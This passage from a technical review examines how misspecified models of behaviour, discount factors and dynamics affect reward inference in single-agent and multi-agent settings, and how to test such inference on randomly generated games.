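With this measure, Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a distance below 1 when the demonstrator's policy differs even slightly from the model's. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward cause small changes in the policy, as they do in both noisy models.

Their construction uses a small reward and its negative. An agent at temperature 1 chooses repeatedly between A and B. Under the first reward, A is worth 0.005 and B is worth −0.005, and the agent chooses A 50.25% of the time. Under the second, the values are reversed and it chooses A 49.75% of the time. The policies are almost the same, but the rewards are at distance 1. An observer would need about 160,000 choices before the expected excess of A over 50% was twice its standard error, and an error in the behavioural model of more than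 a quarter of a percentage point could reverse the conclusion.

An agent with so little at stake is an unlikely demonstrator, but setting a minimum reward size would not exclude such cases, because shaping can make rewards larger without affecting behaviour. Adding 10 to both values gives 10.005 and 9.995 in one case and the reverse in the other, and the agent behaves exactly as before. The minimum would have to apply after removing the shaping, which here means applying it to the difference between A and B.

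A slightly wrong model of behaviour can also cause a large error in the inferred reward when actions differ greatly in value. At temperature 1, an agent choosing among actions worth 0, −10 and −20 takes the first action 99.995% of the time. Swapping the other two values hardly changes its behaviour but moves the reward by a distance of 0.5.

### A slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong dynamics

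Skalse and Abate proved that, for all three standard models, any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, rules out a guarantee better than a distance of 0.5. The only exception is a wrong discount factor in an environment where actions never affect the next state. In their first paper, they had presumed that an observer with nearly the right discount factor and transition probabilities would recover nearly the right optimal policies.

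They explain the result for discounting with a three-state example, in which an agent can go straight from the start to the goal or detour through an intermediate state. Suppose the detour gives a reward of 0 on its first step and 100 on its second, and the observer knows both rewards. The demonstrator has a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, so the detour is worth 95 to it. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and infers the reward for the direct route from how often the demonstrator takes it.

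| True reward for direct route | Demonstrator prefers | Inferred reward for direct route | Better route at 0.95 (true reward / inferred reward) | Better route at 0.99 (true reward / inferred reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | Detour, by 2 | 97 | Detour / direct | Detour / detour |
| 97 | Direct, by 2 | 101 | Direct / direct | Detour / direct |

In the first row, a planner that uses the inferred reward and the demonstrator's real discount factor takes the wrong route. In the second row, the error appears when the planner uses a discount factor of 0.99. The planner then makes the same choice as the demonstrator, but a more patient agent with the demonstrator's goals would have taken the detour.

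The inferred reward is off by 4 in both rows, which is the error in the discount factor multiplied by the delayed reward of 100. If the discount factor were off by only 0.001, the delayed reward would have to be 4,000 to have the same effect. The theorem puts no limit on the size of rewards, so however small the error in the discount factor, some delayed reward is large enough to have this effect.

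For wrong dynamics, Skalse and Abate use a grid whose edges wrap around. The demonstrator moves on a slippery surface, where an attempt to go right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work in the same way. The observer believes that every move goes as intended. The following two rewards fit their description:

| Actual movement | First reward | Second reward |
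|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery surface, an attempt to go right yields an average reward of 1 under both reward functions, so the demonstrator behaves identically. Without slipping, one function favours going right and the other favours going left. If only 1% of moves slipped, the second function would have to give diagonal moves a reward of 199 to remain indistinguishable from the first.

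Knowing the form of the reward can remove such pairs. For example, if only one transition in the environment gives any reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are optimal. But the observer then has to be right about the form.

### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they too begin with a worst case in which a small bias in behaviour leads to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. This can happen if the observer's model is slightly wrong at the true reward but fits the behaviour perfectly at a distant one, because the observer will then infer the distant reward.

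Two assumptions exclude such cases. A single reward must fit the demonstrations best, and the fit must become worse quickly enough as one moves away from it, a condition called strong log-concavity. Let θ be the parameters of the reward and L(θ) the average log-probability that the observer's model gives to the demonstrator's actions. Write θ\* for the true parameters and θ̂ for the inferred ones. The bound then takes three steps:

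1. The inferred parameters fit at least as well as the true ones, so L(θ̂) − L(θ\*) is not negative.
2. This difference is at most D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's actual policy and the model's policy at the true reward. It measures how wrong the model is, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.
3. Strong log-concavity with constant c means that the difference is at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ\*‖².

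Together these give

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

The squared error in the reward is therefore at most proportional to the error in the model. Hong and colleagues derive similar bounds for demonstrators who have wrong beliefs about the dynamics or an unexpected discount factor.

The bound is looser when c is smaller. For a Boltzmann choice between two actions at temperature 1, the multiplier 2/c is about 44 if the actions' values can differ by up to 3, and about 810 if they can differ by up to 6. The multiplier grows roughly exponentially as the possible difference increases and the demonstrator's choices become more predictable.

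The researchers tested the theory with simulated demonstrators on 8-by-4 grids, with a reward of 3, a 30% chance of slipping and a discount factor of 0.98. They also tested it on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, with demonstrations from ten people. In both settings the inferred rewards became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to the demonstrators' behaviour.

These results are stronger evidence than the theoretical bounds for such tasks. If each step on the grid earns between 0 and 3, no policy can be worth more than 150. Under the usual worst-case calculation, an observer who puts the chance of slipping at 31% instead of 30% could misjudge a value by as much as 74. But ten people and a few chosen biases are a narrow test. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality on random decision problems harmed inference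 more than the biases themselves did.

### Why the two results are compatible

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that a single best-fitting reward rarely exists in practice, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether strong log-concavity normally holds. It does not hold if the reward can be any function, because potential shaping changes the reward without changing behaviour. The fit does not get worse in that direction, so c is zero. The bound applies only when the reward has few enough parameters that no such direction remains, as when the observer of the detour infers only the value of the direct route.

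That example agrees with both theories. The error of 4 is exactly proportional to the error in the discount factor, as Hong and colleagues' work would suggest. In units of reward, the error is only about 4%, but it reverses which route is better because the two routes differ by only 2. The contrast is greater in the choice between A and B, where the squared Euclidean distance is 0.0002 and the STARC distance is 1.

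Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for all rewards, including very large ones that nearly cancel, whereas Hong and colleagues fix the form of the reward and require informative behaviour. An observer is closer to the case Hong and colleagues study if they can limit the size of the rewards, have few parameters to infer and see the demonstrator make some mistakes. Fitting a flexible neural network to expert play is closer to Skalse and Abate's case.

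### From one agent to several players

The negative results also apply to games, because a single-agent problem is a game in which the other players have no influence. A guarantee for all games would therefore have to cover the single-agent cases in which Skalse and Abate rule one out. The positive results need more argument, because Skalse and Abate leave environments with several agents to future work. Extending their bounds to games is an inference from the single-agent theory and has not been proven.

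It starts from the induced MDP, which player i faces when the others' policies π₋ᵢ are fixed. Its transition probabilities are

Pᵢ(s′|s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) P(s′|s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the others' joint actions a₋ᵢ. The others' behaviour is part of the dynamics, and an observer who is wrong about it is wrong about the dynamics, even with perfect knowledge of the rules. A player who misjudges the others similarly resembles a single agent with wrong beliefs about its environment, which is one of the cases that Hong and colleagues treat.

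Let e be the total absolute error in the probabilities of the others' joint actions, in whichever state it is largest. The error in the induced transition probabilities is then at most e. If the others act independently, their individual errors add up, so ten opponents with an error of 0.02 each can produce a total of 0.2. The others' actions also affect player i's average reward directly. With rewards between −R and R, the two effects together can change the value of an action by at most

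eR / (1 − γ)².

If player i's induced problem also satisfies the conditions of Hong and colleagues, the error in the inferred reward remains bounded in terms of e. But with γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the model of the other players can shift a value by as much as R, the largest reward available in a single step.

The game of Chicken shows how rare actions enlarge the error. Suppose a driver at temperature 1 meets others who go straight 5% of the time, and a crash has a payoff of −10. The expected payoff of going straight is then 0.5 higher than that of swerving, so the driver goes straight 62% of the time. Now suppose an observer knows every payoff except that of a crash. If the observer thinks the others go straight 4% of the time, they infer a crash payoff of −12.5, and if they think it is 1%, they infer −50.

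The slippery grid also has a close counterpart in games. To one player, the opponent's action is a random outcome, so moving reward between the opponent's actions without changing the average is a form of redistribution. In the game Q, with payoffs 2, −1, −1 and 1, the column player's equilibrium strategy makes both of the row player's actions worth 0.2. Both would still be worth 0.2 if the two rows of payoffs were swapped, so that the row player wanted the actions to differ. But if the column player chose its first action half the time, the row player would prefer its first action under Q and its second under the swapped payoffs.

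*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves an error bound for several agents when an observer estimates the experts' joint policy and the transition probabilities from data. For every reward that fits the true behaviour, there is a nearby reward that fits the estimates. The distance between them depends on the error in the transition probabilities and on whether the observer wrongly believes that the experts use some action. The bound covers estimation errors but not experts who follow a different solution concept.

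The single-agent result on temperature only partly carries over to multi-agent settings. If the observer infers a player's reward from that player's choices alone, a wrong temperature still only rescales the reward. In a zero-sum game, the observer usually combines both players' choices, and the earlier example with unequal temperatures showed that this can distort the payoffs rather than just rescale them.

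### When the other players adapt

All of this assumes that the others keep their policies. If someone changes the rules, or a newcomer joins, the others will usually respond, and every player's induced dynamics change. In a game, the dynamics also change whenever an opponent learns, even if the environment stays the same. The observer then has to transfer the inferred reward to the new dynamics. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models of behaviour can guarantee that the reward will transfer to arbitrary new dynamics, even when the model is exactly right. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a single-agent example where every policy in the new environment has unlimited worst-case regret over the rewards that fit the demonstration, unless the observer restricts those rewards to a bounded set.

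Adaptation can also enlarge or reduce the original error. Suppose an error in the row player's inferred reward would move its predicted probability of choosing the first action by one percentage point if the column player did not react. In the common-interest version of Q at temperature 2, the column player follows the row player and reinforces the shift, so the prediction moves by about 1.5 points. In the zero-sum version at the same temperature, the column player moves the other way, and the shift shrinks to about 0.7 points.

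At temperature 0.5, the common-interest game has three widely separated equilibria, so a small error in one player's reward can change which one the observer predicts. A bound that holds the other player's policy fixed does not limit how far the prediction can move.

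## Testing robustness on randomly generated games

Theory can show what an observer's wrong assumption may do in the worst case, but rarely how often it does harm in ordinary games. Simulations can measure that frequency if they cover enough games.

Testing on a single hand-made game is not enough to show that a method is robust. In the soccer studies, a strong prior covariance helped because it encoded facts that were true of that game, and the same priors could have ranked differently in another game. A test on one game will also probably miss a method's bad failures if they occur in only 5% of games. Even 50 games without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level.

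### A test procedure

A robustness test needs games in which the researcher knows the true rewards and controls the players' mistakes. It can run as follows:

1. Draw the rules of a game from a stated generator: the players, actions, states and transition probabilities.
2. Draw each player's true rewards from a known distribution.
3. Choose a solution concept, a type of mistake and a level of mistakes. Compute the resulting policies and sample a record of play. The mistakes might be payoff-sensitive noise, random slips, fixed habits or limited reasoning.
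4. Infer the rewards from this record once for every combination of prior and assumed rationality level in a grid.
5. Score each set of inferred rewards in the original game, and then in altered versions with a new opponent, new transition probabilities or an added payoff of known size.
6. Repeat with many games, and report how much the scores vary as well as their averages.

In the matched cell of the grid, the observer's prior is the distribution used in step 2, and the behavioural model is the process used in step 3. Any error there comes from limited data and from differences between rewards that cannot be inferred from play. All other cells are mismatched, and the effect of a wrong assumption is the difference between a mismatched cell's score and the matched cell's score in the same game. Because every cell uses the same record, games that are hard for any observer do not distort the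 comparison.

The matched cell also checks the software. If the rewards come from the prior and the play comes from the likelihood, a Bayesian observer's 90% credible regions contain the true rewards 90% of the time on average, and no other estimate has a lower average squared error than the posterior mean. If a mismatched observer reliably does better, either the code is wrong or that observer has information the matched one lacks.

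Experiments need a common unit for the level of mistakes, and the share of value that the players lose is easier to compare across games and types of mistake than temperature is. The same temperature can produce almost perfect play in one game and almost random play in another, depending on the size of the payoffs.

### Wrong temperatures in 10-by-10 games

The simulations in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* cover one row of such a grid, varying only the assumed temperature. The researchers generated zero-sum games with ten actions per player, where each payoff was a weighted sum of five known features. They drew the features and weights from a standard normal distribution and scaled the weight vector to length 1. The players followed a quantal response equilibrium at temperature 2, and the observer saw 10,000 rounds.

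The researchers compared their method, which estimates the temperature, with the method of Liao and colleagues, which requires it as an input. The error is the distance between the estimated and true weight vectors, averaged over 50 trials. The last column gives the error of an observer who got the vector's direction exactly right but its length wrong.

| Temperature used by the observer | Average error | Standard deviation | Error from rescaling alone |
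|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the data | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.031 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.045 | 0.124 | 1 |

The errors in the last two rows are almost exactly what rescaling predicts, though the researchers present them as significant estimation errors that show why their method is needed. Halving the assumed temperature halves every estimated weight, which gives an error of 0.5 for a weight vector of length 1, and doubling it gives an error of 1. Sampling error accounts for the rest, bringing the totals to about 0.51 and 1.04.

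Applied to the same data, all four versions estimate the same direction. One minus the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true vectors, which ignores length, would average about 0.009 in every row. A newcomer to the game would choose the same minimax strategy with any of the estimates, and an observer who combined each estimate with its own temperature would predict the same noisy play. The error in the table thus rises more than sevenfold, from 0.140 to 1.045, without any change in play in the original game. It is also twice as large for a temperature of 4 as for a temperature of 1, although each temperature is wrong by a factor of two.

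The method that estimated the temperature did slightly better than the one that used the true temperature because the researchers gave the first method the true length of the weight vector, which removes the error in one of five directions. If errors were equally large in all directions, the average would fall by about 11%, from 0.140 to 0.125, which is close to the reported 0.124. The researchers therefore supplied the stakes in place of the temperature. In a separate test on 20-by-20 games, they assumed lengths from a tenth of the true length to ten times it. As expected from the theory, this affected only the scale of the estimates.

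The players in the main test were very noisy. The payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, but a player averages them over ten opposing actions, so the expected payoffs of its own actions have a standard deviation of about 0.3. At temperature 2, a player would typically choose its favourite action about 13% of the time and its least favourite about 8%. Every action then appears hundreds of times in the record, which suits a method that takes logarithms of frequencies. The results do not show how well the method would perform with skilled players, who rarely use their worse actions.

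Some wrong assumptions change the direction of the estimate as well as its length. In one test of such an assumption, the researchers hid one of the five features from the observer. The errors in direction and in predicted play both fell with more data. However, the researchers compared the estimated direction with the best possible weights on the four remaining features, which leaves out the effect of the missing one. If the error is measured against the true payoffs, omitting a feature adds about 0.12 to the directional error on average. This increase is over ten times the sampling error of 0.009, and more data cannot remove it.

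### What each score misses

The game Q, with payoffs 2, −1, −1 and 1 to the row player, shows how far scores can disagree. Suppose one observer infers 2Q, which doubles every payoff, and another infers −Q, which reverses every sign. A third mistakes noisy play at temperature 1 for Nash play and infers payoffs of 1.60, −0.95, −1.44 and 1, as in an earlier example. A new row player then takes over and relies on the inferred payoffs. The reward distances below ignore any constant added to all payoffs.

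| Score | 2Q | −Q | Noise mistaken for Nash play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward distance | 2.60 | 5.20 | 0.45 |
| Scale-free distance (one minus cosine) | 0 | 2 | 0.015 |
| Change in probability of first action | 0 | 0 | 0.089 |
| Loss against a best-responding opponent | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Loss against an opponent who always plays first action | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The third game has the smallest reward distance, even though it is the only one of the three that harms the newcomer against a best-responding opponent. Under scale-free distance, 2Q correctly counts as harmless in the original game, but the third game still looks almost perfect.

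Scale-free distance also ignores errors in the scale of the payoffs. Suppose someone fines the row player 1 for each use of the first action, and the newcomer plays as the column player instead. The newcomer's correct strategy is to choose its own first action 60% of the time. A newcomer who believes the payoffs are 2Q underestimates the fine relative to the other payoffs, chooses that action 50% of the time and loses 0.2 per round.

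Policy divergence, here the change in the newcomer's strategy, does not detect the reversed interests in −Q because both games have the same equilibrium. It can also count differences that do not affect the payoff, such as a preference between two equally good actions. The loss against a best-responding opponent directly measures how much payoff a strategy loses, but it does not detect −Q for the same reason.

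A transfer test can detect −Q only if the alteration causes the error to affect the result. Replacing the opponent with one who always plays the first action reveals the reversed interests but not the third observer's mistake. A test therefore needs several alterations, and at least one should change the size of a payoff by a known amount.

In general-sum games, Freihaut and Ramponi's Nash imitation gap replaces the loss against a best-responding opponent. The gap is the most that any player could gain by deviating. When the inferred rewards have several equilibria, the gap depends on which one the researcher evaluates. An inferred reward can introduce new, harmful equilibria, and reporting only the gap for the best equilibrium would hide them.

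### Noisy records of a market

Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, tested a different mismatch, in which the records do not fit any exact equilibrium. They simulated 20 firms selling in seven markets. Each firm can reach only some of the markets and decides how much to supply to each of those. Prices fall as total supply rises. The observer sees how much the firms supply under various demand conditions and estimates the parameters of demand and cost.

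The researchers compared two ways of measuring how badly a set of parameters fits. The established method, inverse variational inequalities, takes the slope of each firm's profit at the observed quantity and extends it in a straight line to the far end of the firm's range. Their own loss sums the profit each firm could actually gain if it alone changed its quantity.

Suppose a firm can choose any quantity x from 0 to 10 and its profit is −(x − 5)²/2 plus a constant, so its best choice is 5. If the observer records 5.2, the firm could gain only 0.02 by moving to 5. But extrapolating from the slope at 5.2, which is −0.2, to x = 0 gives an apparent gain of 1.04, 52 times as large. Estimating gains this way can therefore make a small recording error look like a serious departure from equilibrium. On games sampled at several noise levels, the new loss remained accurate, while the established method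 gave degenerate estimates.

Feik and colleagues measured how well the method predicted equilibria under unseen demand conditions, and the error in its parameters after scaling them to length 1. Predictions can be perfect while the parameters are wrong, because the observed equilibria may not determine the parameters. They also prove that a small loss implies accurate predictions, but only for a class of games with a single equilibrium and limits on how sharply payoffs curve. Games with several equilibria lack this guarantee, so a test on single-equilibrium games could make the method look more reliable than it is on other games.

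### How the generator shapes the result

Even the simplest generators, which fill a matrix with independent random payoffs, produce very different kinds of games. In a zero-sum game, a pure equilibrium is a payoff that is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column. Suppose the matrix has m rows and n columns. Any given payoff shares its row and column with m + n − 2 others, and these m + n − 1 numbers are equally likely to fall in any order. The payoff is an equilibrium in (m − 1)!(n − 1)! of the (m + n − 1)! orders. There are mn payoffs and at most one can qualify, so the probability that the game has a pure equilibrium is

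m! n! / (m + n − 1)!

Roberts, in *Nash equilibria of Cauchy-random zero-sum and coordination matrix games*, traces this formula to a 1957 paper by Goldman. The formula gives 2/3 for a 2×2 game and 0.000108, or about one in 9,200, for a 10×10 game. For 4×3 games it gives 0.2, close to the proportion of 0.1997 that Cook (2020), in *Large matrices rarely have saddlepoints*, found in 10,000 simulated games.

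If the two players' payoffs in an m × n game are independent of each other, each outcome is a pure equilibrium with probability 1/(mn), so a game of any size has one pure equilibrium on average. In large games, the number of pure equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so the probability of at least one is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Dresher (1968) proved in *Probability of a Pure Equilibrium Point in n-Person Games* that this limit holds for any number of players.

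| Random payoffs | 2×2 | 10×10 | Very large games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 66.7% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Independent for each player | 87.5% | 67.2% | 63.2% |
| Common interest | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In randomly generated symmetric games, where the players have the same options and payoffs, the probability of at least one pure-strategy Nash equilibrium approaches about 78% as the number of strategies grows, according to *The Limit Distribution of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*.

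Most random 2×2 zero-sum games have a pure equilibrium, but almost no 10×10 ones do. This affects inference because pure play gives the observer only inequality constraints on the payoffs, whereas mixed play also gives equality constraints. If players are nearly rational, a method might seem to improve as games grow only because the type of equilibrium has changed.

The generator also determines whether a test covers equilibrium selection. A random zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, so a method that handles selection badly could pass every zero-sum test. A random 10×10 common-interest game with payoffs drawn from the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution has about 51 equilibria on average, counting mixed ones, according to Roberts's formula.

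When a game has several equilibria, the result also depends on the program that computes the demonstrators' policies. *Nash Equilibria in Random Games* proves that large general-sum games with random payoffs very probably have an equilibrium in which the players use only a few actions. A program that searches for such equilibria first will produce demonstrations that contain little information about the other actions.

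### Random games with many states

For games with several states, *Blind Inverse Game Theory* draws the distribution over next states uniformly at random from all possible distributions, separately for each joint action in each of eight states. Each player has five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1.5. The error in the recovered rewards shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, whether the observer knows the transition probabilities or estimates them.

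This generator favoured the method in several ways. The researchers chose long-run values that were weighted sums of the known features, as the method assumes, and then worked backwards to find rewards that would produce them. They sampled every state equally often, whereas real players may rarely visit some states. They also did not alter the games after inferring the rewards. With new transition probabilities, the same rewards would generally no longer produce long-run values of the assumed form, so a transfer test would be a mismatched cell even if the original test was matched.

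Random transitions also make future rewards matter less to players' choices. With eight states, the expected value of the next state varies across joint actions a third as much as value varies across states, and with 100 states, a tenth as much. Players then have little influence over the next state, and the game begins to resemble a series of unrelated one-step games. In driving and soccer, by contrast, one move largely determines the next position, and a goal may take many moves to reach. A generator with random transitions is therefore likely to understate the harm from wrong discount factors or wrong dynamics.

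### Structured families of games

One alternative is to draw games from families that researchers already study. For *Run the GAMUT*, Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues searched several hundred books and papers and identified 122 such families. They wrote 35 generators, which cover the 71 families they found a workable way to generate, including congestion games, price competition and the prisoner's dilemma.

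Independent uniform payoffs would produce a game from any of these families with probability zero, because the families require exact relationships between payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma family here, for example, both players face the same four payoffs, and independent draws have zero probability of matching exactly. If only the order of the payoffs matters, about one random 2×2 game in 144 is a prisoner's dilemma for both players.

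Nudelman and colleagues also showed how much the choice of game family can matter. They ran three learning algorithms on 100 two-player, two-action games from each of 13 families, and no algorithm was best in every family. WoLF usually outperformed Minimax-Q, but Minimax-Q did better in the Traveler's Dilemma. Their experiments concerned learning and computing equilibria, but reward inference depends on the same properties of games, so its results may vary as much.

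One GAMUT generator is especially useful for testing inference because it controls the correlation between the players' payoffs. At a correlation of 1 the players have a common interest, and at −1 a two-player game is zero-sum. A researcher could vary the correlation in small steps to find where an observer who assumes a zero-sum game begins to fail.

A library of structured games such as GAMUT can be biased. *An empirical study of finding approximate equilibria in bimatrix games* (Fearnley, Igwe and Savani, 2015) found that almost all GAMUT games have pure equilibria. An earlier study had used GAMUT to conclude that support enumeration, which tries small sets of actions first, typically finds equilibria faster than the Lemke–Howson algorithm. The 2015 study added families of games that generally lack pure equilibria. In one such family, where players compete for a prize through costly effort,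 the Lemke–Howson algorithm succeeded and support enumeration failed.

Scaling all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 made one known family of games unsuitable, because a few of its payoffs were so large that nearly all the others ended up close to 0. If these games were used to test reward inference, the same scaling at a fixed temperature would make players almost indifferent between many of their actions. Their choices would then carry little information about their rewards, and a researcher might mistakenly blame the inference method.

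Random draws may also miss the worst cases. Fearnley and colleagues tested an algorithm that often found policies from which no player could gain more than 0.01 by switching. They then used a genetic algorithm to search for difficult games, and found a 5×5 game in which a player could gain 0.3385, close to the theoretical limit of 0.3393. Researchers could search similarly for the games and mistakes that most mislead an observer with a given wrong assumption.

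### Random payoffs and human play

In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people playing randomly generated two-action games. There were 2,416 games, counting each once from each player's side, with whole-number payoffs from 1 to 50. Participants changed opponents after every game and received no feedback until the end.

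The researchers excluded random games without a pure equilibrium, so the data contain nothing like Q. They also reduced the number of games in which a player has a dominant action, one that is best whatever the other player does. With independent payoffs, at least one player has such an action in three quarters of 2×2 games but in almost no 10×10 games. Dominant actions make a wrong solution concept look less harmful, because a player with such an action does not need to predict the opponent.

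Zhu and colleagues scored each model of behaviour on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for a neural network trained on the choices. Nash equilibrium reached 24%. A model with one step of reasoning, a fixed noise level and aversion to risk reached 82%. A model with two steps of reasoning reached 96% when the players' noise and their beliefs about the opponent's noise could vary from game to game. People were noisier in more complex games, such as those that required more steps of reasoning or had more unequal payoffs.

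A test that uses one temperature for all its games leaves out how the noise in people's choices varies from game to game. To include this variation, a researcher could raise the temperature in complex games while the observer assumes it is constant. The observer would then mistake the extra noise for lower stakes.

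## What misspecification means for learning from people

A test on random games can measure an observer's errors because the researcher chose the players' rewards. When the players are people, their true rewards are unknown, and their mistakes follow patterns that no standard model fully captures. The observer has to use their behaviour alone to infer both what they want and how they turn those wants into actions.

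### Separating goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and the planner p is a behavioural model that contains all the person's biases. The observer has to infer p instead of assuming it. A pair explains a policy π if the planner turns R into π, written p(R) = π.

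Even if the observer knows the person's policy π perfectly, so that more data cannot help, the behaviour excludes no reward, because any reward explains it when combined with a planner that produces π whatever the reward. So whatever a system acting on the person's behalf does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could.

The usual response is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue in four steps that this does not help:

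1. Any pair that explains the behaviour is also a program for generating it, since one can run p on R. No pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn π into a pair that explains it but says nothing useful about goals. One such pair has a planner that always follows π and a reward of zero. Another has a planner that maximises immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does. A third reverses both signs of the second.
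3. These degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex, because it has to describe every bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The reasonable pair is also hard to distinguish from its sign-reversed counterpart. If a person maximises R, a planner that minimises reward explains the same behaviour with −R and takes hardly any more code. In the logit model of noisy play, reversing the signs of both the payoffs and the temperature leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so telling the game Q from −Q requires assuming that players prefer higher payoffs.

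### How much the argument rules out

The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these simple operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive people's goals from their behaviour.

This evidence suggests that the reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program for it might work by representing what the person wants and how they pursue it. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones. A simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for every extra bit of code, so if the reasonable pair were ten bits shorter, the prior would favour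 it by about 1,000 to 1. But using a different programming language could reverse a difference of that size.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the planner that always follows π, since it runs about as fast as π. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still combine two of them by using one in some situations and another in the rest.

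The observer can still predict behaviour, because all the pairs predict the same actions. The differences between the pairs matter when a system tries to do better than the person or has to act in their place.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about rewards or planners that behaviour cannot confirm. Nash equilibrium, a positive temperature and a prior over rewards are examples. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they presumably share many such assumptions.

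A follow-up post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that a short assumption can pick out a complicated reward. Its example is a program that searches an agent's code for one part that scores possible histories and another that uses the scores to choose actions, then returns the scoring rule, however long it is. The program would find no such parts in a human brain and would return a reward of zero, so inferring a person's reward would require a more elaborate version.

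Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show why it helps to look inside an agent. Alice has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and believe from her cards that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two rewards are exact opposites. An observer could tell which is right by examining her decision procedure, provided they knew what its parts stood for. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, if the observer assumes that she still wants the same thing.

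### Biases that reveal goals

If the observer does know how a person is biased, the bias can make the person's goals easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated biased people by changing the standard calculation of an action's value, one part at a time. Some chose noisily, some overestimated their control over events or the chance of a good outcome, and others planned only a few steps ahead. They generated 20 random decision problems with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards, and computed the exact posterior from records of up to 30 steps.

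For every type of bias except one based on loss aversion, there was some strength at which an observer who knew the bias learned more about the reward from the longest records than from optimal behaviour. Many rewards often lead to the same optimal behaviour, and mistakes can help to tell those rewards apart, as with the noisy followers in Stackelberg games.

They found the same effect in a simulated merge. A driver wants to move into a lane where two cars are going slower than the driver would like. The four possible rewards differ in how much weight they put on speed, and the observer knows how many steps ahead the driver plans.

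| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

Random guessing among four rewards also gives 25%, so the observer learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver, who merged between the two cars under every reward. The short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them. The first two losses almost exactly match those of an observer for whom this behaviour split the four rewards into two and two, or into one and three. The other cars kept a constant speed and never reacted, so the driver faced a single-agent problem.

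Wrongly assuming noisy rationality did more harm than the biases themselves, and could even make the inference less accurate than the prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider, and an observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the small reward is nearly as good. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength often avoided most of this harm. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness did less damage than assuming noisy rationality. However, each simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people have a mixture.

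### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from behaviour. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument shows that this is not enough, so Shah and colleagues also assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

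The tasks were random 14-by-14 mazes with seven rewarding or harmful squares. There were six kinds of simulated demonstrator: one optimal, two that overvalued immediate rewards, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident. Each kind also came in a noisy form. The observer saw 8,000 demonstrations. In the version with known rewards, it used 7,000 of them to train a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. In the other version, it first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together.

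The table gives the true reward earned by acting on the inferred one, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Observer's planner | Without noise | With noise | All demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, learned from an optimal starting point | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
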